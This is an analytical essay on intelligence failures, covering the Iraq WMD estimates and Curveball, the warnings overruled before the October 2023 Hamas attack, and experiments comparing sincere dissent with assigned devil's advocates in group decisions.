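The biological weapons judgment depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. That service passed his statements to the DIA's human intelligence branch but refused to let the CIA question him until 2004. The DIA branch circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. It considered itself a "conduit" and did not try to check whether he was truthful.

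The agencies attributed the mobile laboratories to several sources. Three other people had described them, but each had provided only one report. The DIA declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and analysts started using it again in July. Another took back his story in 2003.

Counting worthless or repeated reports as independent evidence can greatly inflate an estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the laboratories exist, and each source's report is three times as likely if they exist as if they don't. One source raises the chance to 43%, and four independent sources raise it to 95%. If the other three are worthless or repeat the first, the chance should stay at 43%. A hundred reports from Curveball also count as one source, but the CIA's reports often gave analysts no way to tell whether a series came from one person or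 several.

People in the CIA had doubts about Curveball for more than two years:

- In May 2000, an American officer met him and suspected a drinking problem. The officer also noticed that he spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none.
- In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories supposedly took. Analysts suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure built to deceive them.
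- In April 2002, another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of his reporting.
- That autumn, an officer from the service handling him warned the head of a CIA division that he might be a fabricator.

The division chief said he passed the warning on but did not think it very important, because he assumed the agencies had other good sources. Some officials knew about Curveball's problems but not how much depended on him. Others knew how much did but later denied knowing about the problems, and some weapons analysts knew both and still trusted him.

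The division's representative challenged one of those analysts at a meeting on 19 December 2002. The analyst defended Curveball's reports as detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting deferred to her as the "master" of the case. As with the tubes, technical plausibility counted for too much, because a chemical engineer can describe a workable laboratory that does not exist.

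On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council. Nobody had told him about the doubts. The division chief later said he had warned both the CIA's director and its deputy director before the speech, but both men denied it. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. Travel records had shown that he was outside Iraq at the time he gave for an accident he claimed to have witnessed.

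Curveball's story also changed the minds of some chemical weapons analysts who had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little left. They reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader of the estimate would have seen two alarming judgments that seemed to support each other, without knowing that the second was partly based on the first.

The other main evidence for chemical weapons came from satellite images of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of this type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, and analysts thought they were seeing more of them from March 2002. However, the United States had started photographing suspected weapons sites much more often that month, and many analysts didn't know. Satellites had not regularly photographed some depots before, so analysts had no baseline for them. If a truck is at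 a depot one day in five, ten days of photographs will show it about twice and twenty days about four times, even if nothing at the depot has changed.

The analysts then inferred that the trucks carried chemical weapons, that Iraq had therefore distributed such weapons to its forces, and that it must have resumed production within the past year. If each step is 80% likely given the previous one, the last conclusion is only 51% likely. The commission called building one inference on another "layering", and blamed the agencies for dropping the uncertainty at each step.

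Foreign intelligence services appeared to confirm the American view, but they had been exchanging reports without revealing their sources, so several services could rely on the same person without realising it. The agencies' agreement was not independent confirmation, because they shared sources, the memory of having underestimated Iraq before 1991, and the assumption that Saddam Hussein still had something to hide.

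### What the three inquiries found

The first report, from the Senate Intelligence Committee in July 2004, blamed groupthink, a group's tendency to protect its shared view from challenge. The Los Angeles Times reported in *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* that the committee thought groupthink had left CIA analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its programmes. The committee also found that the agencies had not used their formal ways of challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocates and "red teams" that argue an opponent's case.

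Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, published his *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* the same month. He found that British analysts had tended to overreact to past errors, which risked turning worst-case estimates into the "prevailing wisdom". He also saw a case for structured challenge by a devil's advocate or red team. British assessments had relied on the same reports of mobile laboratories, which Butler judged seriously flawed.

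The Robb–Silberman Commission noted that in twelve years the American agencies had produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. The official responsible for estimates on the region said it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as a red-team exercise. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics had told the agencies to share more information so that analysts could connect it. The commission thought Iraq showed a different problem, because most analysts held the same view and interpreted new information to fit it.

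The commission recommended formal contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome", but called them an incomplete solution. It said analysts also had to compare explanations as they weighed each piece of evidence. In its chapter on reform, *Analysis*, it proposed that managers responsible for high-priority subjects make sure policymakers saw the agencies' disagreements and the reasons for them.

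Procedures would not be enough if managers discouraged dissent. CIA weapons analysts told the commission that their managers rewarded work that fitted the consensus. After the invasion, one analyst argued that Curveball was lying and another wanted to correct the chemical weapons judgment. Both had to leave their centre. In a 2004 survey, 23% of analysts across the CIA's analysis directorate said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views.

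The commission found no evidence that analysts had changed a judgment under political pressure, though it accepted that the expectation of war had affected how they worked. James Pfiffner is more critical in *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq*. He argues that the administration tried to influence the intelligence process, without fully succeeding, and claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed.

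### Would better analysis have changed the conclusion?

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had studied for the CIA why it failed to foresee Iran's revolution, argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better methods would have made the analysts less confident about Iraq, but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden its programmes and obstructed inspectors, so it was reasonable to think that it still had something to hide. In fact, Saddam had destroyed the weapons but wanted his enemies to remain unsure.

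The commission mostly agreed. It doubted that more imaginative analysis would have produced the right answer, and noted that even senior Iraqi officers apparently believed the weapons existed. Hindsight also makes the analysts' methods look worse. *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017) points out that few people would have cared about the analysts' overconfidence if the weapons had been found.

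His argument is more convincing for chemical and biological weapons than for the nuclear programme. The commission thought a fair assessment of the tubes would have pointed to rockets. Since the CIA and DIA said their nuclear judgment depended on the tubes, correcting that mistake should have changed the judgment.

Lower confidence would also have made it easier for new evidence to change analysts' minds. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active weapons programmes. Suppose each round of inspections had a 60% chance of finding weapons if they existed, independently of the other rounds. An analyst who began 95% sure would still be 75% sure after two unsuccessful rounds. One who began 80% sure would be down to 39%, and should think the weapons probably didn't exist.

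American and British intelligence did not reassess their estimates in the last month before the war, when Saddam was finally cooperating. Jervis suggests that American analysts had realised by the end of 2002 that the war would happen whatever they wrote, and had stopped doing serious, unbiased work. More cautious estimates might therefore not have prevented the war. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the scholars' blog Duck of Minerva, quotes reporting that neither Bush nor his national security adviser read the whole estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it.

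### The reforms

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, between the Senate and commission reports. It created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies. The director had to set up a process for alternative analysis and assign a named person or office to ensure that agencies did it where appropriate. The act also required someone to review finished assessments for quality, and barred that reviewer from helping to produce them. Analysts could take concerns about bias or political pressure to another official in the director's office.

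Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, turned these aims into standards for written analysis. Several deal directly with the failures of 2002:

- **Sources:** Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of the sources behind their judgments.
- **Uncertainty:** They must explain how likely they think a judgment is, how confident they are in it, and why.
- **Assumptions:** They must distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.
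- **Alternatives:** They should identify and assess plausible rival explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or a mistake would have serious consequences. They should also name signs that would make each alternative more or less likely.

The directive sets standards for the finished product but does not prescribe a single technique for meeting them. Researchers have since tested whether the best-known techniques improve judgment, and agencies must now also consider whether AI-written assessments can meet the standards.

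These rules would have helped most with Curveball. The agencies would have had to disclose how heavily they relied on a man the CIA had never questioned, and to explain how their view would change if Iraq was no longer hiding weapons. The rules would have helped less with the tubes, because the estimate already included the rival explanation and the reasons for it. An agency can meet the standard on alternatives by describing a dissent fairly and keeping its original conclusion. The directive does not require the agency to look for evidence that would settle the dispute, such as the specifications of an Italian rocket.

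## The October 2023 attack on Israel: automated sensors and overruled warnings

On Saturday 7 October 2023, a Jewish holiday, fighters from Hamas, the armed Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border barrier and attacked army bases and communities in southern Israel. They killed more than 1,200 people and abducted 251. The army had expected its sensors and intelligence services to warn it, and had left few troops on the border.

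Several people raised the alarm before the attack, some of them months ahead, and their superiors overruled them. Israel's reliance on technology in place of people probably made the failure worse, but it does not seem to have been the deciding cause.

Hanauer and Connell (2024) gathered much of the public evidence in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American non-profit research organisation. The study relies heavily on press reports. Aman's analysts and collectors blamed each other after the attack, so some of the individual accounts need caution.

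### The warning system around Gaza

The barrier was a concrete wall six metres high that cost about $1.5 billion. It had sensors to detect movement and attempts to break through, and remote-controlled machine guns that in theory reduced the number of soldiers needed. Machines did much of the monitoring, but observers, most of them young women doing their military service, still watched the border through cameras, interpreted what they saw and reported it.

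Even if the sensors had worked perfectly, they would have given only a few minutes' notice, because they detected people approaching the fence, not preparations for an attack. Hamas had studied the sensors, and its fighters cut their power or destroyed them at the start. The observers depended on the same equipment, so they were a poor backup once the attack began.

Earlier warning had to come from intelligence, and Israel had been cutting back its work on Gaza for years.

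| Part of the system | What changed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence | From 2021, Unit 8200, Aman's signals and cyber unit, had fewer people working on Gaza and paused collection at night and on weekends. It also stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies | Iran and cyber threats came first, and officers thought Hamas's tactical communications would not give useful warning |
| Public sources | The army downgraded Hatzav, the unit that read Arabic social media and state media, in 2016 and closed it in December 2021 | The intelligence services put less value on public sources |
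| Human sources | Shin Bet had fewer informants in Gaza than ever | It lost easy access after Israel left Gaza in 2005 and Hamas took over in 2007, and its priorities changed |
| Analysis of Hamas's ground forces | Only three people in the army's Gaza Division still did this work | Intelligence shifted to rockets after Hamas fired thousands of them in 2021 |
| Troops | Three battalions guarded the Gaza border on the day of the attack, while 35 were in the West Bank | The government gave priority to protecting Israeli settlers |

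The Review Department, Aman's devil's advocate office, had also shrunk. By 2023 it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists.

Most of these decisions followed from a belief about Hamas. Israel's leaders thought that the group wanted to govern Gaza and keep the money coming in from Qatar and from Gazans working in Israel, and that it could not carry out a large ground attack. Israelis called this belief a "concept", the word they had used for the mistaken theory of 1973. There was little point in listening to Hamas's radios all weekend if the belief was right, but each cut also removed evidence that might have shown it was wrong.

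Hamas encouraged the belief. In May 2023, while Israel was exchanging fire with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, Hamas gave Israel intelligence about that group. This made Hamas look like a possible partner.

### Who warned, and who overruled them

More than a year before the attack, Israeli intelligence obtained a 40-page Hamas invasion plan, which the army code-named Jericho Wall. The plan called for Hamas to attack on a sabbath or Jewish holiday, use drones to knock out cameras and communications, and then strike army bases and kibbutzim, the farming communities near the border. The attack of 7 October followed the plan almost exactly.

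In May 2022, officers briefed the heads of Aman and Southern Command, the regional command responsible for Gaza, on the plan. In July, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer presented it to senior commanders and called it the gravest threat the army faced in defending Israel. Senior officers replied that the plan was aspirational and beyond Hamas's abilities.

They may have been right about Hamas's abilities in 2022. The worse mistake was that nobody then told analysts to watch for signs that Hamas was carrying out the plan. Hanauer and Connell suggest that the army could have wargamed the plan to see whether Hamas was capable of it. As with the Italian rocket in the Iraq case, those in charge felt too sure of the answer to run an inexpensive test.

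The observers had evidence that Hamas was rehearsing. In the weeks before the attack, they saw its elite Nukhba force drilling almost every day. Fighters practised on copies of kibbutzim, observation posts and an Israeli tank. They flew drones along the fence and seemed to know where the cameras were. Other people came up to the fence with maps and dug holes. Superiors told one observer these were just farmers, and a senior commander threatened another with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". Officers and analysts who did consider the drills thought they were for show.

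Hanauer and Connell suspect that sexism made the observers easier to ignore, and several who survived agree. The observers' low rank probably mattered too. Neither can be the whole explanation, because senior officers also disregarded the head of the Review Department, a man whose job was to challenge them.

In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, whom the press identified only as "V", linked Nukhba training to the captured plan, a connection the army had not asked anyone to look for. She reported that several Nukhba battalions were training twice a week, apparently to seize kibbutzim, and were preparing for "the real thing". A long exercise that month resembled the plan. Several colleagues agreed with her.

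A senior intelligence officer called her scenario "completely imaginary" and said that analysts had to separate what Hamas did for show from what was realistic. A colonel in the Gaza Division also dismissed the comparison. V tried again shortly before the attack, writing to the division's intelligence chief and other senior officers that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper".

Her warnings did not get past mid-level officers. She had sent them by email, and nobody put them into a system where other analysts would find them. On 3 October, Unit 8200 briefed the head of Aman for 90 minutes without mentioning them. According to a former commander of the unit, its commander on 7 October did not know about Jericho Wall, although the unit had obtained it.

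The Gaza Division had another chance to reconsider in late September, when its commander asked for an analysis of border security. The analysis reported weekly drills by six Hamas battalions. The division's intelligence officer played down the drills and concluded that Hamas would keep the peace because it gained so much economically from calm. The officer repeated the reasoning of 1973, giving more weight to the enemy's supposed interests than to evidence of what its forces were doing.

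The Review Department questioned those supposed interests. Its head wrote to senior political and military officials on 21 and 26 September, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it had seen deep changes in the strategic situation. He repeated the argument in a speech to intelligence officers on the 26th and in a presentation to the head of Aman on the 27th.

There is no public record of a reasoned reply to these papers. At about the same time, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, the defence minister, the army chief and the head of Shin Bet agreed in a discussion of the border protests that Hamas did not want to escalate. The department's warning was also much less specific than V's. The department's head later said he had imagined terrorist attacks and attempted kidnappings, which would have called for different preparations from an invasion by thousands of people. He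 had challenged a mistaken assumption, but V had the details that would have shown how serious the mistake was.

A human source gave Shin Bet a more specific tip, that Hamas was planning a major attack for the week after Yom Kippur, which fell in late September. Shin Bet considered the source credible, but managers did not pass the report up because they assumed that other intelligence would confirm an attack if one were close. Israel had cut back the collection most likely to provide that confirmation. Aman's director had similarly dismissed a warning in 1973 because he relied on listening devices.

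### The night of the SIM cards

About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work better inside Israel. Around 1:30 a.m., Shin Bet and the head of Southern Command alerted the office of the army chief, Herzi Halevi. His staff woke him two hours later, and he discussed the news with senior officers.

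Hamas had activated Israeli SIM cards during earlier exercises, so the officers decided this was another exercise. They agreed to return to the subject later and did not change the deployment on the border. Halevi did tell Aman to re-examine its information without assuming that Hamas wanted to avoid war. Hanauer and Connell found no earlier request from a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza.

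The army's head of operations had already held a separate consultation, which produced no firm explanation. He asked Unit 8200 for more intelligence, but it was the early hours of a Saturday, and the unit had stopped collecting intelligence on Gaza at night and on weekends.

From the cards alone, an exercise was probably the more likely explanation. Suppose Hamas always activates the cards before an attack, but also does so on one ordinary night in 100. If the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 5,000, an activation raises it from 0.02% to about 2%. An officer who assumed each activation was an exercise would be right about 98% of the time.

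That doesn't settle what the officer should do, because an unnecessary alert does far less harm than an unprepared border. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, said that one hour's warning would have let him block the roads and put the local security squads on alert. The officers on the calls treated the question mainly as one of interpretation, but they could have woken the troops without changing their interpretation.

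*October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) reports newly cleared intelligence findings that list five other signs that night, including movements by rocket and anti-tank units and the arrival of Hamas's military chief, Mohammed Deif, in an emergency shelter. These signs were not independent, because a large exercise could also involve rocket and anti-tank units. Deif's move to a shelter is harder to explain that way, so it would have been useful evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

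### How repeated drills became normal

When an observer reports a drill and no attack follows, her commander has a reason to worry less about the next one. After dozens of drills, the commander may stop reading the reports closely. Hamas added to this effect by encouraging demonstrations at the fence so that large crowds there would look routine.

This learning is partly rational. If Hamas often drills without attacking, a drill is weak evidence of an attack that week. But each drill also makes Hamas better at attacking, so the same reports should have lowered the officers' estimate of how likely an immediate attack was and raised their estimate of what Hamas could do. They mostly drew the first conclusion. Hanauer and Connell found no sign that analysts had asked whether the improvement in Hamas's tactics might also point to a change in its intentions.

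Anomaly detection software could also come to treat repeated drills as normal. This is an inference from how such software works, since there is no public evidence that a learned detector dismissed the drills in Gaza. Many systems update their baseline to adapt to harmless changes, and a slow enough build-up becomes part of that baseline.

Suppose a detector compares each week's border incidents with the average of the previous eight weeks and raises an alert if the new figure is at least 50% higher. Incidents start at 10 a week and grow by 5% every week. Each week's figure is only about 24% above the recent average, so the detector never raises an alert, although after 30 weeks there are 43 incidents a week. If it had compared each week with the average of the first eight weeks instead, it would have raised an alert in week 13.

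With a fixed baseline, the detector would raise an alert every week from week 13 onwards, and its operators would be tempted to reset the baseline, just as the maintainers of security rules add exclusions to suppress false alarms. Software can track long-term trends as well as sudden jumps, but someone has to decide in advance that a trend matters.

The observers did notice the trend. They reported that people at first inspected the fence once or twice a week, then every day, and finally almost constantly. Their superiors had enough information to see the change but judged the reports one at a time.

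### Was automation to blame?

Roni Numa, a retired general who heads the army's inquiry into Jericho Wall, thinks technology played a large part. In remarks reported in Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), he criticised intelligence officers for relying on it at the expense of knowing Arabic language and culture. Milshtein, a former head of Aman's department for Palestinian affairs, makes a similar criticism in *50 years and one day* (2026) and also blames groupthink and contempt for the enemy.

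Some of the evidence supports them. Remote-controlled guns and a sensor-equipped wall made it easier to leave the border thinly guarded. Closing Hatzav removed people who read what Gazans wrote publicly. An analyst who had followed Hamas's speeches and sermons for years might have doubted that the group had given up fighting in exchange for work permits. Nobody can know how many objections such people would have raised if Israel had kept or hired them.

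But technology was not the reason for most of the cuts. The government moved troops to protect settlers in the West Bank. Shin Bet lost informants because it lost access to Gaza. Unit 8200's cuts reduced technical collection as well as staff, so they are hardly an example of machines replacing analysts. The belief that Hamas was not a serious threat explains these decisions better than faith in sensors does.

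The people who remained also came close to the right answer. The observers saw the rehearsals, V matched them to the plan, and the Review Department challenged the assumption that led everyone else to dismiss the rehearsals. Officers with more authority rejected or ignored all three. The 1973 failure had happened in much the same way, although the border was not automated then.

Gershon Hacohen, a reserve general, goes further. He told the Israeli broadcaster Arutz Sheva in November 2026 that more warnings would still not have changed the outcome, because the army had misunderstood what kind of attack was possible and had not prepared to defend against it. His claim is probably too strong for the final night, when an hour's notice could have saved lives, but it is more convincing for the preceding year.

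The two explanations overlap because cuts to collection left the dissenters with less evidence, which made them easier to dismiss. Hanauer and Connell think analysts might have made a more persuasive case if Israel had collected more on Hamas's preparations. But they conclude that the army already had enough to prevent or greatly limit the attack, if officials had analysed the intelligence properly, shared it and acted on it.

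They also doubt that a bigger Review Department could have convinced leaders who were so unwilling to hear that Gaza had changed. They think the department's separation from other analysts helped it think independently but also made it easier to ignore. Their doubt about convincing leaders is hard to reconcile with their advice that Israel should train its analysts in structured analytic techniques, since better arguments would have gone to the same commanders. Such training might have done more good among mid-level officers, who decided which warnings went any further.

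Anomaly detection software might have helped with one part of the problem. The observers' reports were not going into a shared database, and a system that collected them could have shown that the drills were increasing and linked them to Jericho Wall. It would also have given a report the same weight whether it came from a conscript or a colonel, unless its developers had designed it to do otherwise.

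However, its alerts would have gone to the officers who thought the drills were for show. It could have given the observers and V supporting evidence, but replacing them with it would have removed people who understood what the drills were for and kept objecting after a superior had said no. An operator can close a software alert with one click, and no message disputing that decision would follow in September.

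### The inquiries

The army published its investigations in February 2025 and concluded that it had failed to protect Israeli civilians. It had believed that Hamas was more interested in governing than in fighting. The worst case it had imagined was a ground attack at up to eight points along the border, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. The investigators also found that Hamas had come close to launching the attack on earlier occasions, so some of the repeated activity that officers had classified as drills may have been preparation for a real attack that Hamas then postponed.

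Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, appointed a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman to check this work. In November 2025 the panel found some of the investigations inadequate. It blamed long-standing organisational and cultural failures, and said the army had held intelligence good enough to support a warning. It also called for a fuller examination of how the army had handled Jericho Wall, and Numa's team took this on. These findings fit the view that Israel's main problem was how officers treated information they already had.

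The army has also blamed individuals, some of whom dispute it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the Gaza Division on the morning of the attack has filed objections, according to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026).

The army ran all of these inquiries, and an army panel is poorly placed to judge the politicians who set the army's priorities. A state commission of inquiry could judge them. The president of the Supreme Court appoints its members, and it can summon witnesses and make recommendations about named people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7*. The Agranat Commission reported within months of the 1973 war, but in early December 2026, more than three years after the 2023 attack, Israel still had no state commission to investigate it.

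Netanyahu's coalition had repeatedly blocked a state commission. It preferred a six-member committee chosen by politicians, and its bill to create that committee passed a first reading in July 2026 (Ettinger, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*, 2026). The October election then gave his opponents control of parliament's agenda. On 25 November, members voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading for a five-member state commission, which would have to publish an interim report within a year. The bill still needed three more readings (The Straits Times, *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*, 2026).

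On 4 December, Netanyahu offered for the first time to accept a state commission, as part of a unity government deal and provided both sides agreed on the judge to lead it. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026) reported that his opponents thought the offer contradicted what his team had told them privately.

The October Council, which represents many of the victims and bereaved families, has campaigned for a state commission. In August 2026 it published testimony from soldiers, border observers and security officials (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*). The council said that personnel were afraid to raise warnings, nearly three years after the army ignored the observers at Gaza. The council has a stake in showing that the army has not reformed, and its witnesses may not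 be typical.

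## Experiments on real dissent, assigned devil's advocates and team discussion

The border observers and the Unit 8200 sergeant who warned of an attack in 2023 believed their warnings. Aman's Review Department has a duty to object, whether or not its head believes the objection. Psychologists have compared these two kinds of disagreement, real and assigned, in experiments, where they can change one thing at a time.

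A dissenter who actually holds the contrary view usually helps a group more than a devil's advocate assigned to argue it, though an assigned advocate still tends to be better than no opposition. The evidence on discussion is more mixed. Volunteer forecasters became more accurate when they worked in teams, but groups that already agree can become more one-sided by talking.

### Groups that begin with the wrong answer

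A hidden profile is a problem in which each member of a group holds part of the evidence, and only the pooled evidence shows the best option. One example is the three people who all preferred B although their combined facts favoured A. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to find the best option in a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts.

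Stasser and Titus expected initial disagreement to help, but their 1985 experiment did not show this. Groups chose the right candidate 12% of the time when the facts pointed two members to one wrong candidate and two to another, and 24% of the time when the facts pointed everyone to the same wrong candidate. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, thought the method might be at fault. Stasser and Titus had handed out facts meant to produce particular mixes of opinion, but at most 15 of their 57 groups held the intended mix.

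Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore asked people for their opinions first and used the answers to form the groups. German students played members of an airline's selection committee, choosing one of four pilots. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. In a trial run, 87% of students who saw all ten facts about each candidate chose C. In the hidden-profile groups, each student saw only six facts about each candidate, with three good and three bad for C, and four good and two bad for each rival. In another trial run, only 11% of students who saw this version preferred C.

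Each student memorised the facts, named a favourite and handed back the sheet. The experimenters then put the students into groups of three, told them that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew things the others didn't, and asked for a unanimous choice. The results for 135 groups were as follows.

| Opinions before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
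| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one of them preferred C | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong at first. A quarter of those groups chose candidate C, whom no member had supported at the start, so a vote on their initial opinions could not have produced that choice. But the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and would have missed the usual cut-off if one fewer of the 46 groups had chosen C.

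The evidence that having one supporter of C helps is stronger (p = 0.001). That person had no ally and no more evidence than anyone else, yet most groups ended up choosing C. The experimenters had to rely on students who happened to prefer C, and those students may have been better judges, which could explain some of the advantage. A lone dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split, with success rates of 44% and 43%.

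Videotapes of the discussions suggest why disagreement helped. Groups that agreed from the start talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the facts. One such group mentioned none, because its members named the same candidate and stopped. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. They were also less inclined to keep repeating facts that everyone knew or that supported their own favourites. Facts about C came up as a by-product of arguing about the other candidates.

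An organisation could unintentionally create the worst of these conditions if its analysts all read the same AI-drafted assessment before forming an opinion. They may then all begin with the same favourite explanation and see little reason to mention what each of them alone knows. This is an inference, since the experiment involved no AI.

Disagreement doesn't guarantee that group members share what they know. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave online groups a similar problem in which each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. Only 32.6% of the 46 unaided groups agreed on the right one, and an AI facilitator raised the figure to 56.5%. Each group held six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, and the unaided groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of them.

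Warning people about the problem may not fix it either. In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) used group exercises to teach people how shared facts or their own first preferences can sway them. The trained groups discussed more facts but made no better decisions. Dissent improved decisions only in groups without the training. Success depended more on how individual members weighed the facts than on which facts the group discussed. The Iraq estimate went wrong in a similar way. Its text included the evidence that the tubes were for rockets, but most agencies gave that evidence too little weight.

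### Looking for evidence on the other side

Groups also decide what information to gather next. In 2002 the CIA chose not to get the specifications of an Italian rocket because it thought it already knew what Iraq's tubes were for. Groups in laboratory experiments behave similarly.

In the usual experiment, a group makes a preliminary decision and then chooses which articles to read from a list of expert articles, each with a one-sentence summary showing which side it supports. Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, ran this experiment with groups of three whose members already agreed. German naval trainees deciding whether the country should have a professional army picked an average of 2.3 supporting articles and 0.9 opposing ones. School students deciding whether to shorten their schooling by a year picked 2.2 and 1.5. The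 preference for supporting articles was large among the trainees (partial η² = 0.54) and much smaller among the students (0.10).

Some groups expected to rebut counterarguments afterwards, so they had good reason to read the other side. This expectation removed the bias among the students but made no difference to the trainees. After a third experiment, Kerschreiter and colleagues attributed the difference to confidence. Moderately confident groups adapted their reading to the task, while highly confident ones looked for support for their own view whatever the task. An order to prepare for criticism may therefore have the least effect on highly confident groups, such as an intelligence service that is sure there will be no war, even though these groups need it most.

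Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real disagreement with an assigned devil's advocate as ways to prevent one-sided information search. They put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the advocate to prevent one-sided search, and confidence again seemed to be an important part of the explanation. The experiment measured what people asked to read, so it shows that real disagreement made the search more balanced but doesn't show whether the groups reached better answers.

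### Why a role-played objection does less

A devil's advocate might fail because they argue half-heartedly. The review *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may present an adopted position less confidently than one they believe. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ruled out this explanation in a test of devil's advocates by giving sincere and pretend dissenters the same script.

Nemeth describes the first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. Every participant favoured a low sum. The messages that seemed to come from the other three were pre-written. In some sessions, one of those three appeared to argue for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

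Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate wrote more in defence of their original view, so the exercise had made them less critical of it.

It seemed possible that an advocate would do better if everyone knew that she believed her arguments. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with a management problem. An accomplice typed the same comments in each of four conditions:

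- She was a sincere dissenter.
- She was a devil's advocate, and nobody knew her real opinion.
- She was a devil's advocate who, as everyone knew, disagreed with what she was arguing.
- She was a devil's advocate who, as everyone knew, believed what she was arguing.

Participants who had faced the sincere dissenter later proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced a devil's advocate. The kind of devil's advocate made no difference. The accomplice held the same belief and used the same words in the first and last conditions, and the only difference was that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate in the last. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind and don't see the courage that sincere dissent takes.

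These experiments have two important limits. Nemeth measured thoughts and ideas, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more creative solutions are not necessarily better. The dissenters also followed a script, so they could not answer objections as a good advocate would. Reading a contrary opinion on a screen may have quite different effects from arguing with the person who holds it.

Nemeth thinks one substitute comes close to real dissent. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she described an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing a paper on why the decision is wrong and then defend it under questioning. Aman's research division did something similar in 2000, when Captain Levy wrote a paper against the division's own forecast for Lebanon. The firm is only one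 example, and Nemeth did not compare its results with those of firms that skip the exercise.

### The case for assigning someone anyway

Management researchers have reported better results for devil's advocates. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise more than twenty years of work on devil's advocacy and on dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan. Both techniques improved performance compared with expert advice that nobody opposed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two further reviews that found better group decisions with such techniques, but warn that the techniques also give a discussion more structure, which may account for part of the benefit.

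Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy in groups whose members held different facts. Groups that used it made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism, and caution that it may help less when the right answer is harder to find.

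The management results can be reconciled with Nemeth's, because they mostly show that an advocate is better than no opposition, whereas Nemeth showed that an advocate is worse than a sincere dissenter. An advocate may also be more useful in a hidden profile than in Nemeth's experiments. The other members have to reply and may mention facts that only they know, even if the advocate hasn't made them really doubt their view.

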